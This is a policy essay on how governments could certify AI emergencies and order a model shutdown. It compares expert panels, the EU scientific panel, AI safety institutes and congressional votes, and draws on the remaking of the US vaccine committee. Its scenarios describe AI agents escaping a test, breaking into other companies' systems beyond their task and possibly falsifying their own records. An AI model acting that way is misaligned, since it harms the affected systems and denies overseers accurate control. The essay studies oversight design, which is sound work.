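Suppose Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer's call reaches CISA at 6 pm on Friday, and the director's staff spend an hour asking what the agents have done. The homeland security secretary then phones the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could issue an order by 9 pm. A president could act faster, but this is fast enough for most of the cases in the previous section.

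The secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Several hundred agents inside other companies' systems are almost certainly pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The developer's lawyers might argue that the structured-testing exclusion applies, and the secretary's lawyers would reply that the agents had left the test. A developer that had volunteered the information because it wanted help might not contest the finding, but one that wanted to keep its model running would have little to lose by contesting it.

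The secretary would next have to choose an order. Suspending the agents' accounts would be the gentlest measure, and the right one if it stopped them. In the test case only a full shutdown would stop them, so the secretary's decision would also affect the hospitals and banks that use the model. The developer would have to warn them, but the bill would not require the secretary to ask how many hospitals could manage without the model. A good secretary would ask anyway, and might delay the shutdown for an hour while the hospitals switched to a backup.

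A mistaken order could be very expensive. Suppose the developer petitions at 9 am on Saturday and the secretary never replies. The petition fails at 9 am on Thursday, 132 hours after the order. At the invented rate of $2 million an hour, those 132 hours plus 12 more to restore service would cost $288 million, and the order would still be in force unless the secretary or the court lifted it. If the order expired after 24 hours unless the secretary renewed it based on new evidence, the same mistake would cost $72 million. By Saturday evening the developer and CISA should know much more about whether the agents are contained, and the secretary would have to consider that evidence before renewing the order.

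## Can an independent expert panel stay independent?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have to consult two other officials before certifying an emergency, but the president can dismiss all three. A panel of outside experts might give a more independent opinion, but it would stay independent only if the president could not easily replace its members. In 2025 the US health secretary dismissed an entire expert panel and began naming replacements two days later.

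### Advice, veto or certification

An *advisory* panel gives an opinion that the certifier may ignore. It need not slow anything down, because an official in a hurry can act before the opinion arrives. That official also remains answerable for the decision. The panel's main value may be the written record, because a president who refused to certify despite a panel's published advice to do so would have to explain why.

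A panel with a *veto* must agree before an official can certify. Certification has to wait until enough members have responded, and if the decision turns out badly, the official and the panel can blame each other. A veto reduces false alarms but increases missed emergencies. In the earlier invented example, an official with a lax rule certified nine real emergencies and thirty harmless incidents. If a panel vetoed twenty-four of the harmless incidents and one of the real emergencies, the veto would be worthwhile unless a missed emergency did more than 24 times as much harm as a false alarm. A veto also can't make an unwilling president certify.

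A *certifying* panel makes the finding itself, so it can act even when the president doesn't want to. It may be quicker than a panel with a veto, since nobody else has to decide. But voters cannot remove its members, and the officials who use the powers can say that the experts left them no choice. The law would also have to make the declaration automatic, or a president could accept the finding but decline to declare an emergency, leaving the powers unavailable.

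### The EU's scientific panel

The closest existing body for AI is the scientific panel that Article 68 of the EU's AI Act created. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out how this works. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU, or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to state the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. It doesn't have to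 do any of this, so an alert is advice with a formal status. It lets the experts raise a danger that officials have overlooked, but the decision stays with the Commission.

The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Every EU country has at least one member and no country has more than three. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most of them work in universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public.

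These rules protect the panel from the industry better than from the Commission, which chose the members and will decide whether to renew them. All 60 terms began together and will end together in mid-2028. If the Commission were unhappy with the panel, it could then replace most of the members without dismissing anyone. The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. If a third of the members want documents from a developer, they must ask the AI Office to request them, and it may refuse.

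The panel does not seem to have issued an alert yet. The Commission's page, last updated on November 5, 2026, mentions none, although an alert might contain business secrets that the Commission would not publish. The page records a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. That was 80 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had stopped long before the meeting, so the delay did no obvious harm, but a panel that takes 80 days to meet could not certify an emergency in time.

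### The remaking of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. It votes in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt each recommendation. Once the director adopts one, most private insurers are legally required to cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, and so is Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

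On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 committee members, citing their financial ties to drug companies. He named the first replacements on June 11 and added more over the following months. He also barred representatives of medical organizations from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, calling the organizations "special interest groups".

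The new committee soon changed its advice:

- In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose at birth.

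The CDC adopted all three changes. In January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then running the CDC, also cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving ACIP, even though Kennedy had already chosen its members.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over an earlier COVID-19 decision, and later challenged the remaking of the committee as well. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that they were likely to win. He found that only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, according to his order as reproduced in the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). Murphy suspended thirteen of the fifteen appointments, the three votes and the January cuts.

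The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Three appeals judges heard the case on October 6, and some doubted that Murphy had the authority to order it. Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the suspension addressed, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The appeal was still pending later that month, when the health department began seeking nominations for new members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026). That newsletter belongs to Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy once chaired and which has tried to join the lawsuit.

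ACIP has not met since December 2025. Nobody can add a new vaccine to the official schedule in the meantime, and IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) reports that the duty to cover a flu vaccine approved in August could be delayed until January 2029. Kennedy's lawyer says any new committee would end up back in court. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* cites experts from The Guardian's reporting, who reply that nothing stops Kennedy from appointing members by the proper procedure.

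### Same name, different judgment

The Affordable Care Act requires insurers to cover whatever ACIP recommends. It names the committee but does not specify who sits on it or how they weigh evidence, so Kennedy did not need Congress to change any law. After the dismissals, insurers had the same legal duty, but different people were deciding what to recommend. The dismissed experts could still publish their opinions, but insurers no longer had to follow them. When the American Academy of Pediatrics issued its own vaccine schedule, Kennedy warned that doctors who departed from the official list would lose their legal protection against lawsuits over vaccine injuries.

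An AI panel would have the same weakness. Even if a statute required the panel's agreement before the president could certify an emergency, a president who wanted a pretext could replace the members one day and get the new members' agreement the next. The president could then truthfully say in the proclamation that the expert panel had agreed. Most of the public would recognize the panel's name but few would know that its members had changed, so the pretext might be more convincing than if no panel existed.

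Kennedy's defenders have a reasonable point about precedent. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone, 2026) points out that President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency removed the members of two scientific committees in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge from advisers he had dismissed. (Robert Malone is one of the thirteen whose appointments Murphy suspended.) The Trump administration then removed Biden's advisers. New governments may want new advice, and a committee that nobody could ever change might lose touch or come under an industry's influence. But these precedents also suggest that dismissing a whole committee is often legal, which worsens the outlook for an AI panel. Murphy objected to the people Kennedy appointed, and his order did not reinstate the old members.

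### What could protect the members?

The protection that worked against Kennedy, at least for a time, was the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires an advisory committee to be fairly balanced in its points of view and its fitness for the work. The rule is slow to enforce. Murphy issued his order 280 days after the dismissals, when all three votes had already taken effect. The Act also may not apply to an AI panel with the power to decide, because it covers committees that advise. Murphy asked whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had put even ACIP outside the Act, and the medical groups answered that ACIP was still mainly advisory because its recommendations took effect only if the CDC director adopted them. That argument would not work for a panel whose votes were binding, so Congress would have to write a balance rule into the panel's own statute.

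Fixed, staggered terms protect against gradual takeover. If a panel had nine members serving six-year terms, with three seats opening every two years, a new president would need two rounds of appointments to choose a majority. But ACIP's members also had fixed, overlapping terms, and Kennedy dismissed them anyway.

Congress could require the president to choose panel members from a list drawn up by, say, the National Academy of Sciences, so that a president who emptied the panel would have to refill it with people whom other scientists respected. The Constitution limits this approach, because presidents, department heads or courts must make the appointments to posts with significant legal authority, and a very short list might leave them too little choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, proposes a board to approve AI systems before release and would have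 both chambers of Congress confirm the board's members, although the Constitution gives the power to confirm appointments to the Senate alone.

The most direct defense would be to protect the panel's members from removal, but the Supreme Court made this much harder on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), on which Congress had relied for 90 years in setting up independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to hold anyone who exercises it accountable through dismissal. An agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against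 private parties.

A panel that certified AI emergencies would probably fall under this rule, since its finding would allow the government to shut down a private company's product. On the same day, the Court left Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in place because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI panel would have no such tradition. The case for protecting members of an advisory panel is stronger because the panel would have no power over companies. Their protection would still be uncertain, though. The Court had earlier allowed an exception for expert bodies without much executive power, but in *Slaughter* it said it was overruling whatever might remain of *Humphrey's*.

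A veto lies in between. Its supporters could call it a procedural condition on the president's finding. The government would answer that the panel controls an executive decision, and the majority's language favors the government. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as saying that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the president. The law can therefore protect a panel well only if the panel has little power. Justice Sotomayor complained in her dissent that the majority left many questions open, including what happens to lower-ranking officers, so some of this may change.

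Procedural rules look legally safer than rules about dismissal, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural requirements for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that needs votes from both parties, but warns that either could slow an agency or stop it from acting. For an AI panel, Congress could also bar new members from voting on a certification during their first 60 days, so a president who replaced the whole panel would have to wait two months for the new members to vote.

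However, that rule would leave the panel unable to act during those months, just as ACIP has been unable to act since Murphy's order. The statute must specify what happens when a panel with a veto cannot vote. If the absence of a vote counts as agreement, a president who wants a pretext can empty the panel and proceed. Counting it as refusal would remove that incentive, but vacancies or a lawsuit could then block the response to a real emergency. A compromise would let the official certify an emergency for 72 hours without the panel but require the panel's agreement for any extension.

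### Should experts decide at all?

The main objection to a certifying panel is that nobody elected its members, yet certifying requires a judgment about harms as well as a technical estimate. Congress could separate the two tasks by writing the threshold into law, for example by requiring officials to certify whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 10 percent. The panel would then only estimate that probability, which is the part experts are good at. Members could still skew their estimates to get the result they preferred, so each should publish a separate figure afterward.

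AI experts also disagree, sometimes widely, as the dispute over a flaw in Fable 5 shows. A panel can still be useful, because its majority can be more reliable than any one member. If each expert is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 78 percent of the time with three experts and about 90 percent with nine. In an AI incident, though, all the experts would be relying on the same developer's logs. If the logs were wrong, the experts could all be wrong together, and adding members would not help much.

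Panels are also slow. ACIP normally meets three times a year, and the EU panel has 60 members in about 30 countries. But an emergency panel could keep three members on call, as hospitals do with surgeons, and arrange a phone call among them in minutes. The figures above suggest that three members can be nearly as accurate as nine.

Finally, many leading AI experts work or have worked for AI companies, and these ties could affect a certifier's judgment. The EU still found 60 members under its rule against current contracts, though Verma and colleagues concede that no regulatory system can fully escape lobbying. Kennedy gave industry ties as his reason for the ACIP dismissals, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule gives a president a respectable ground for removing members who are inconvenient for other reasons. Public declarations of interest would let outsiders check whether an accusation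 of a conflict was true.

### A veto on Friday evening

Suppose Congress has added a nine-member panel to the AI Kill Switch Act. Three members are on call, and two of them must agree before the homeland security secretary can certify an emergency. The developer phones at 6 pm. By 7 pm the secretary's staff have the outline and put the three experts on a call with the developer's engineers. The experts ask whether the agents are still active, and whether any of the companies whose systems the agents have entered can confirm it, since agents can falsify their own records. One expert thinks the evidence is too thin, but the other two agree to a finding. The order goes out at 10 pm, an hour later than it would have without the panel.

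Under the earlier invented figures, with a 30 percent chance that the emergency is real, that hour costs an expected $3 million. If orders expire after 24 hours, and the panel would block half of all false alarms but also wrongly block one real emergency in ten, delaying the response by a day, the veto saves an expected $25 million in wrongful shutdowns. That exceeds the cost of the extra hour plus the roughly $7 million expected cost of wrongly blocked emergencies.

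If the harm doubles every hour, the secretary cannot wait past about 8:30 pm. In that case, the statute should let the secretary order the shutdown first and give the panel until midnight to reject it. A mistaken order that began at 8 pm would cost about $32 million, including the 12 hours needed to restore service.

If the president dismissed all nine members on Wednesday and appointed new ones on Thursday, the new members could agree by 7:15 pm unless the law imposed a waiting period, and a court might need months to decide whether their appointments were lawful. A waiting period would limit the secretary to a 72-hour certification. If the secretary did not want to certify, the experts' veto would never be used, because nobody would call them. Congress could prevent that by requiring the developer to notify the on-call members directly when it notified the government, and by letting them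 publish their advice.

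## Could an AI safety institute do the certifying?

An expert panel has to assemble after a possible emergency is reported, and its members may never have used the model in question. An AI safety institute employs its experts full time, and they have often tested the model already. Britain and the United States each have an institute, but neither can certify an emergency or make a developer hand over a model.

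### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the British government's main office for overseeing advanced AI, but says it lacks regulatory powers and works mostly through influence. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director.

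The US Commerce Department created the American institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that regulators had acted "under the guise of national security". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the bills that mention it still use CAISI.

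Both institutes depend on developers for access to their models. In May 2026 CAISI gained testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements from its website the same month, without explanation. In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finished its testing framework by early August but was still keeping it secret in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government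 nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part.

The order could not have given CAISI statutory duties, because only Congress can do that, and it hasn't. In February 2026 two senators reintroduced a bill to authorize CAISI's work on voluntary standards. According to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee advanced that act on June 25. It would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The Frontier Act would regulate companies much more heavily but doesn't mention CAISI. It would give the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has not moved since the House sent it to two committees in July.

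### What a test can establish

The British institute has the stronger public record. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. Funding may explain much of the difference. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer, which also counts a temporary loan, puts it at about a sixth and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

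Finding vulnerabilities is useful before a release, but a certifier needs to know whether an emergency is happening. Suppose an institute runs a model 100 times in a simulated network, and in ten of the runs its agents attack a machine they had no permission to access. The true rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. That is a serious warning about the model, since a company that ran it thousands of times a day could expect an incident before long. It is much weaker evidence that a particular report describes an emergency.

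Suppose, using invented numbers, that the certifier starts with a 30 percent chance that the report is real. A bad test result might turn up for 90 percent of the models behind real emergencies, but also for 60 percent of those behind false alarms, because a model that breaks rules in tests will set off many harmless alerts too. That result would raise the estimate only from 30 to 39 percent. Now suppose the institute's staff phone the companies whose systems the agents entered, and that what they hear would point to an emergency in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of false ones. If the calls did point to an emergency, the estimate would rise from 30 to 79 percent. New information about the incident will usually help a certifier more than older information about the model.

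A clean test result can't rule out an emergency either. If none of the 100 runs went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 15 agents in every 500.

Earlier testing also helps because people who have watched a model misbehave are better at reading its logs. Testers who had seen the model attack machines outside its task might have been more suspicious of the network scanning that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June.

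### Would the institute's findings survive pressure?

The case for making an institute the certifier rests on this experience, its standing access to models, and its speed. Its staff could start testing a model they already had permission to run within minutes of a call. CAISI seems to have tested Fable only days before the Commerce Department forced it offline, and Chris Fall, its head at the time, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, those evaluations had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If CAISI had been the certifier, the government would at least have had to ask it whether Amazon's technique was dangerous.

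However, giving the institute legal power would change how developers treat it. At present, a company that opens its model to government testers gets free help finding flaws before customers do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive". If the same testers could order the model shut down, the company's lawyers would probably tell it to share as little as possible. An institute that certified emergencies would therefore need a legal right to the evidence, including logs from models that a company uses only internally, and companies that refused would have to face penalties.

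Political pressure would be harder to fix. In 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Fall, resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the head of NIST has run the center since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

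All this happened even though the center's findings bind nobody. A president who cared enough to silence its reports would care much more about a finding that could shut down a company's product or contradict a claim that the danger was a hoax. Some people told AP that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, and reporting more directly to the president would also save time in an emergency. But the president's own staff would then supervise people whose job could require them to contradict him.

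An institute might also cause the incident. Testing whether agents can break into computers means asking them to try, and the Hugging Face breach grew out of such an evaluation at OpenAI. If agents escaped from a government test, the institute would have to certify an emergency it had started, and it would have the same reason as any developer to say the agents were contained. The law would need to assign such cases to someone else, perhaps to the British institute's staff under the two institutes' existing agreement on shared testing.

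CAISI in its current form could do the technical assessment well if it had more money and a right to see the evidence. But it is a poor choice to certify an emergency on its own, because a president could overrule it by replacing one person.

### A department that can demand evidence

Another approach is to give the job to a department with compulsory powers from the start. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, model weights and details of the training data. They could not deploy a system until they had shown that it complied.

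This would solve the access problem. If the developer in the test case had gone through the program, the Energy Department might have a copy of the model in its own laboratories when the call came. But a government store of model weights would be a tempting target for thieves, and the bill creates a license to deploy without providing for an emergency finding. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" would also make a poor trigger for one, because alongside loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure it includes a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, which might be a serious problem but happens gradually.

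Transformer reports that some lawmakers have talked about moving CAISI to Energy, State or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has laboratories, supercomputing agreements with AI companies and long experience with national security work. But it has also kept the Campbell coal plant open under emergency orders. The president can fire its secretary as easily as any other, and could do the same to the head of a new department. Moving CAISI might reduce capture by industry, but it would do little to stop officials from certifying an emergency on a pretext.

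The Frontier Act does little to establish the new office it would create inside Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The draft that preceded the bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and special authority to pay technical experts more. The bill has no funding or hiring provisions for the new office, yet gives it 180 days to write most of its rules. The post expresses doubt that the office would do better than CAISI, which has recently lost Fall and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety.

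### A finding that requires an answer

The law could give the institute a role between advising and certifying. The institute would publish its finding, and a minister would then have to certify or refuse within a fixed time, with written reasons. The minister would still judge which harms the country should risk, but the institute would determine when the minister had to decide.

The nearest existing text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire a licensed private verifier. A verifier that determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model by a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. A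 final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but, under the bill's express terms, would not need the under secretary's agreement.

These limits are better than those in the AI Kill Switch Act. But the bill sets no deadline for responding to a referral, so the secretary could leave it unanswered over the weekend or for good. The verifier is also a company that the developer pays, although the rules would require it to show independence from the industry.

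The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would formally rule out a repeat of the June order, but an official could still give a different reason, as Lutnick did when he cited the danger of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models.

A deadline is worth little unless the law also specifies what happens if the minister misses it. A minister who wants to avoid the decision can wait if silence counts as refusal, but treating silence as certification makes the institute the certifier whenever the minister does nothing. The better rule depends on how likely the institute thinks a real emergency is. Under the earlier invented figures, failing to act for 24 hours in a real emergency costs $240 million, at $10 million an hour, and a mistaken 24-hour shutdown costs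 $72 million, including the time to restore service. Certifying by default is therefore better whenever the institute puts the probability above about 23 percent. Congress could debate that threshold and set it in statute before a crisis.

The statute also has to require publication, since officials stopped CAISI's reports with an instruction. The institute could withhold technical details that might help an attacker and still publish its estimate, when the minister received it, and how the minister answered. Under the present system, a president who refuses to certify leaves no record, and publication would create one. Publication would not stop a minister from certifying on a pretext unless the law also barred certification without a finding from the institute. That bar would give the institute a veto, and a president would then have the same reason to replace its head as to replace a panel.

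### The institute's Friday evening

Suppose Congress has given CAISI a duty officer, a right to developers' records, and the power to start the countdown to a minister's deadline. The developer calls at 6 pm. CAISI's staff tested the model in the spring, so they know that its agents sometimes attack machines that are not part of their task. They spend the first hour getting the logs and the second hour phoning the affected companies. Two companies confirm that the agents are still active. At 8 pm CAISI sends the homeland security secretary a finding that the emergency is 80 percent likely to be real.

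At that probability, each further hour costs an expected $8 million, so a one-day deadline would be far too long. A sensible statute would shorten the deadline as the estimate rose, and here it might allow 30 minutes. The secretary would use that time to find out how many hospitals can manage without the model, which CAISI cannot determine. If the secretary refuses because three large hospitals have no backup, that may be the right decision, and the written reasons will let others judge it. If the secretary doesn't answer, the developer must shut the model down for 24 hours, starting at 8:30 pm.

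Under the Frontier Act as written, the response that evening could be much slower. A verifier that reached its conclusion at 8 pm on Friday might lawfully wait until 8 pm on Monday to refer the case. It would also have to decide whether the incident threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. At a steady $10 million an hour, the damage would reach $1 billion at about 10 pm on Tuesday, but if it doubled every hour, it would get there soon after midnight on Friday night. The verifier would therefore need to know how fast the agents were spreading, and the developer's logs might be the only source.

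## Can a legislature confirm a finding fast enough?

A president can replace a minister, an expert panel or the head of an AI safety institute, but not members of Congress. Because members are elected, their agreement can also give a finding more legitimacy than an adviser's could. The usual objection is that a legislature is too slow for an emergency. How much that matters depends on whether the government must wait for a vote before acting, and on what happens if no vote is held.

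### Prior approval, confirmation and disapproval

A *prior approval* rule forbids officials to use the powers until the legislature has voted. Congress's power to declare war works this way, and Congress has used it quickly. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on the afternoon of December 7, 1941, Washington time. Both houses voted for war the next day, with one member against, and President Roosevelt signed the declaration about 27 hours after the attack began. Everybody agreed on the facts, which is unlikely in an AI incident. Even so, 27 hours would be too long in the earlier invented example, where an official facing a 30 percent chance of a real emergency should wait at most 10.5 hours for a second opinion.

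*Confirmation* lets an official act at once, but the finding lapses unless the legislature votes for it by a deadline. *Disapproval* also lets the official act at once, but the finding stands unless the legislature votes to end it. Both are equally fast on the first evening. They differ in who benefits when the legislature is divided or does nothing. In the United States the president's veto widens that difference, because a president can veto a resolution that ends the president's own emergency, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override a veto. This table assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote:

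| Rule | Votes that end the emergency | Smallest group that can keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 218 representatives and 50 senators, with the vice president breaking the tie |
| Disapproval without a veto | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Disapproval with a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

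Suppose 60 percent of each house thinks a president has certified an AI emergency on a pretext. If the emergency needs Congress's confirmation to continue, it lapses, because only 174 representatives and 40 senators will vote for it. If Congress must instead pass a resolution to end the emergency, and the president can veto it, both houses pass the resolution, the president vetoes it, and the emergency continues because 60 percent is short of the two-thirds needed to override. Under that rule, 34 senators can keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress opposes it.

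Confirmation has the opposite weakness. A majority of one house, or a leader who never schedules the vote, can end a real emergency response.

### How Congress lost its check

Congress first used the middle rule in the table. LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* explains that the Act originally let Congress end an emergency by *concurrent resolution*, a measure that both houses pass without needing the president's signature. Many other laws of the time contained a similar device, known as a legislative veto.

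The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had agreed not to deport him. The House of Representatives then used a legislative veto to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. According to the ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers*, this ruling is to blame for the present arrangement. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

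*Chadha* does not prevent Congress from requiring confirmation. Congress can write a law under which an emergency expires automatically unless both houses pass a resolution to extend it and the president, who would want the extension, signs it.

### The votes since 2019

The present check works only when the president agrees with it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency by February 2025, only one of which had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, when President Biden signed it a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

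The border emergency of 2019 met much stronger opposition. Manne and Weinberger recount in *Trust the Process* that the House voted 245–182 in February to end it and that the Senate agreed on March 14 by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day, Congress could not override him, and he vetoed a second resolution that autumn. Under a 30-day confirmation rule, the emergency would have lapsed on March 17, 2019, unless both houses had approved it. Some of the 59 senators might have voted differently if their votes had decided the matter, since senators risk less by defying a president of their own party when his veto is certain to hold.

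In 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end the energy emergency but voted repeatedly to end the tariff emergencies. In April it voted 51–48 to end the one over Canada. In October it voted to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Brazil (52–48), Canada (50–46) and the rest of the world (51–47), according to *Murkowski Seeks to Reassert Congressional Power Over Foreign Trade and Tariffs*, from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office. None of these resolutions took effect, because the House did not vote on them. The House had voted earlier in the year to block such measures, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, an article on Senator Tim Kaine's website.

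The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency, and the full chamber three more to vote on it. In March 2025 the House suspended these deadlines for a resolution on the Canada emergency by deciding that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days. It could do so because each house controls its own procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records that the House, then under Democratic control, also varied the Act's procedure for the border emergency in 2019.

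Representative Gregory Meeks introduced his resolution on Canada on March 6, 2025, according to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 72*. The House passed it 342 days later, on February 11, 2026, by 219–211. Fortune (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had wanted members to wait for the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, but Republican defections forced the vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026), the Senate was expected to approve the resolution and Trump to veto it. But the resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee on February 12, and LegiList shows no action after that.

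### The ARTICLE ONE Act

The main proposal to replace disapproval with confirmation is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which members of both parties have introduced in several Congresses. A Senate committee approved a version in 2019, and the House Transportation Committee unanimously approved another in 2024, but neither became law. Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, announced the latest version on August 20, 2026 (Cohen's office, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

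The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would work as follows:

1. The president declares an emergency and lists the powers that officials will use, as now.
2. The emergency, and each power on the list, ends after 30 calendar days unless Congress enacts a resolution approving it. Members may remove powers from the resolution, or restore ones that the president listed, but may not add anything else.
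3. If a committee does nothing for ten days, the resolution goes to the full chamber without it. The House then debates it for two hours and the Senate for ten, after up to four hours on whether to take it up.
4. If Congress does not approve the emergency, the president may not declare another one over the same circumstances for the rest of the presidential term.
5. An approved emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it and Congress approves it again. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman would require a larger majority at each renewal.

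Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* points out that, under the bill, any member could force a vote and no senator could filibuster it. Even if a House committee stalled for the full ten days, both houses could vote within about two and a half weeks, provided they were meeting regularly. The bill would still let either house change its own procedure, so a speaker could again have the House stop counting calendar days. But the 30-day limit is not a House procedure, so delay would end the president's emergency rather than prolong it.

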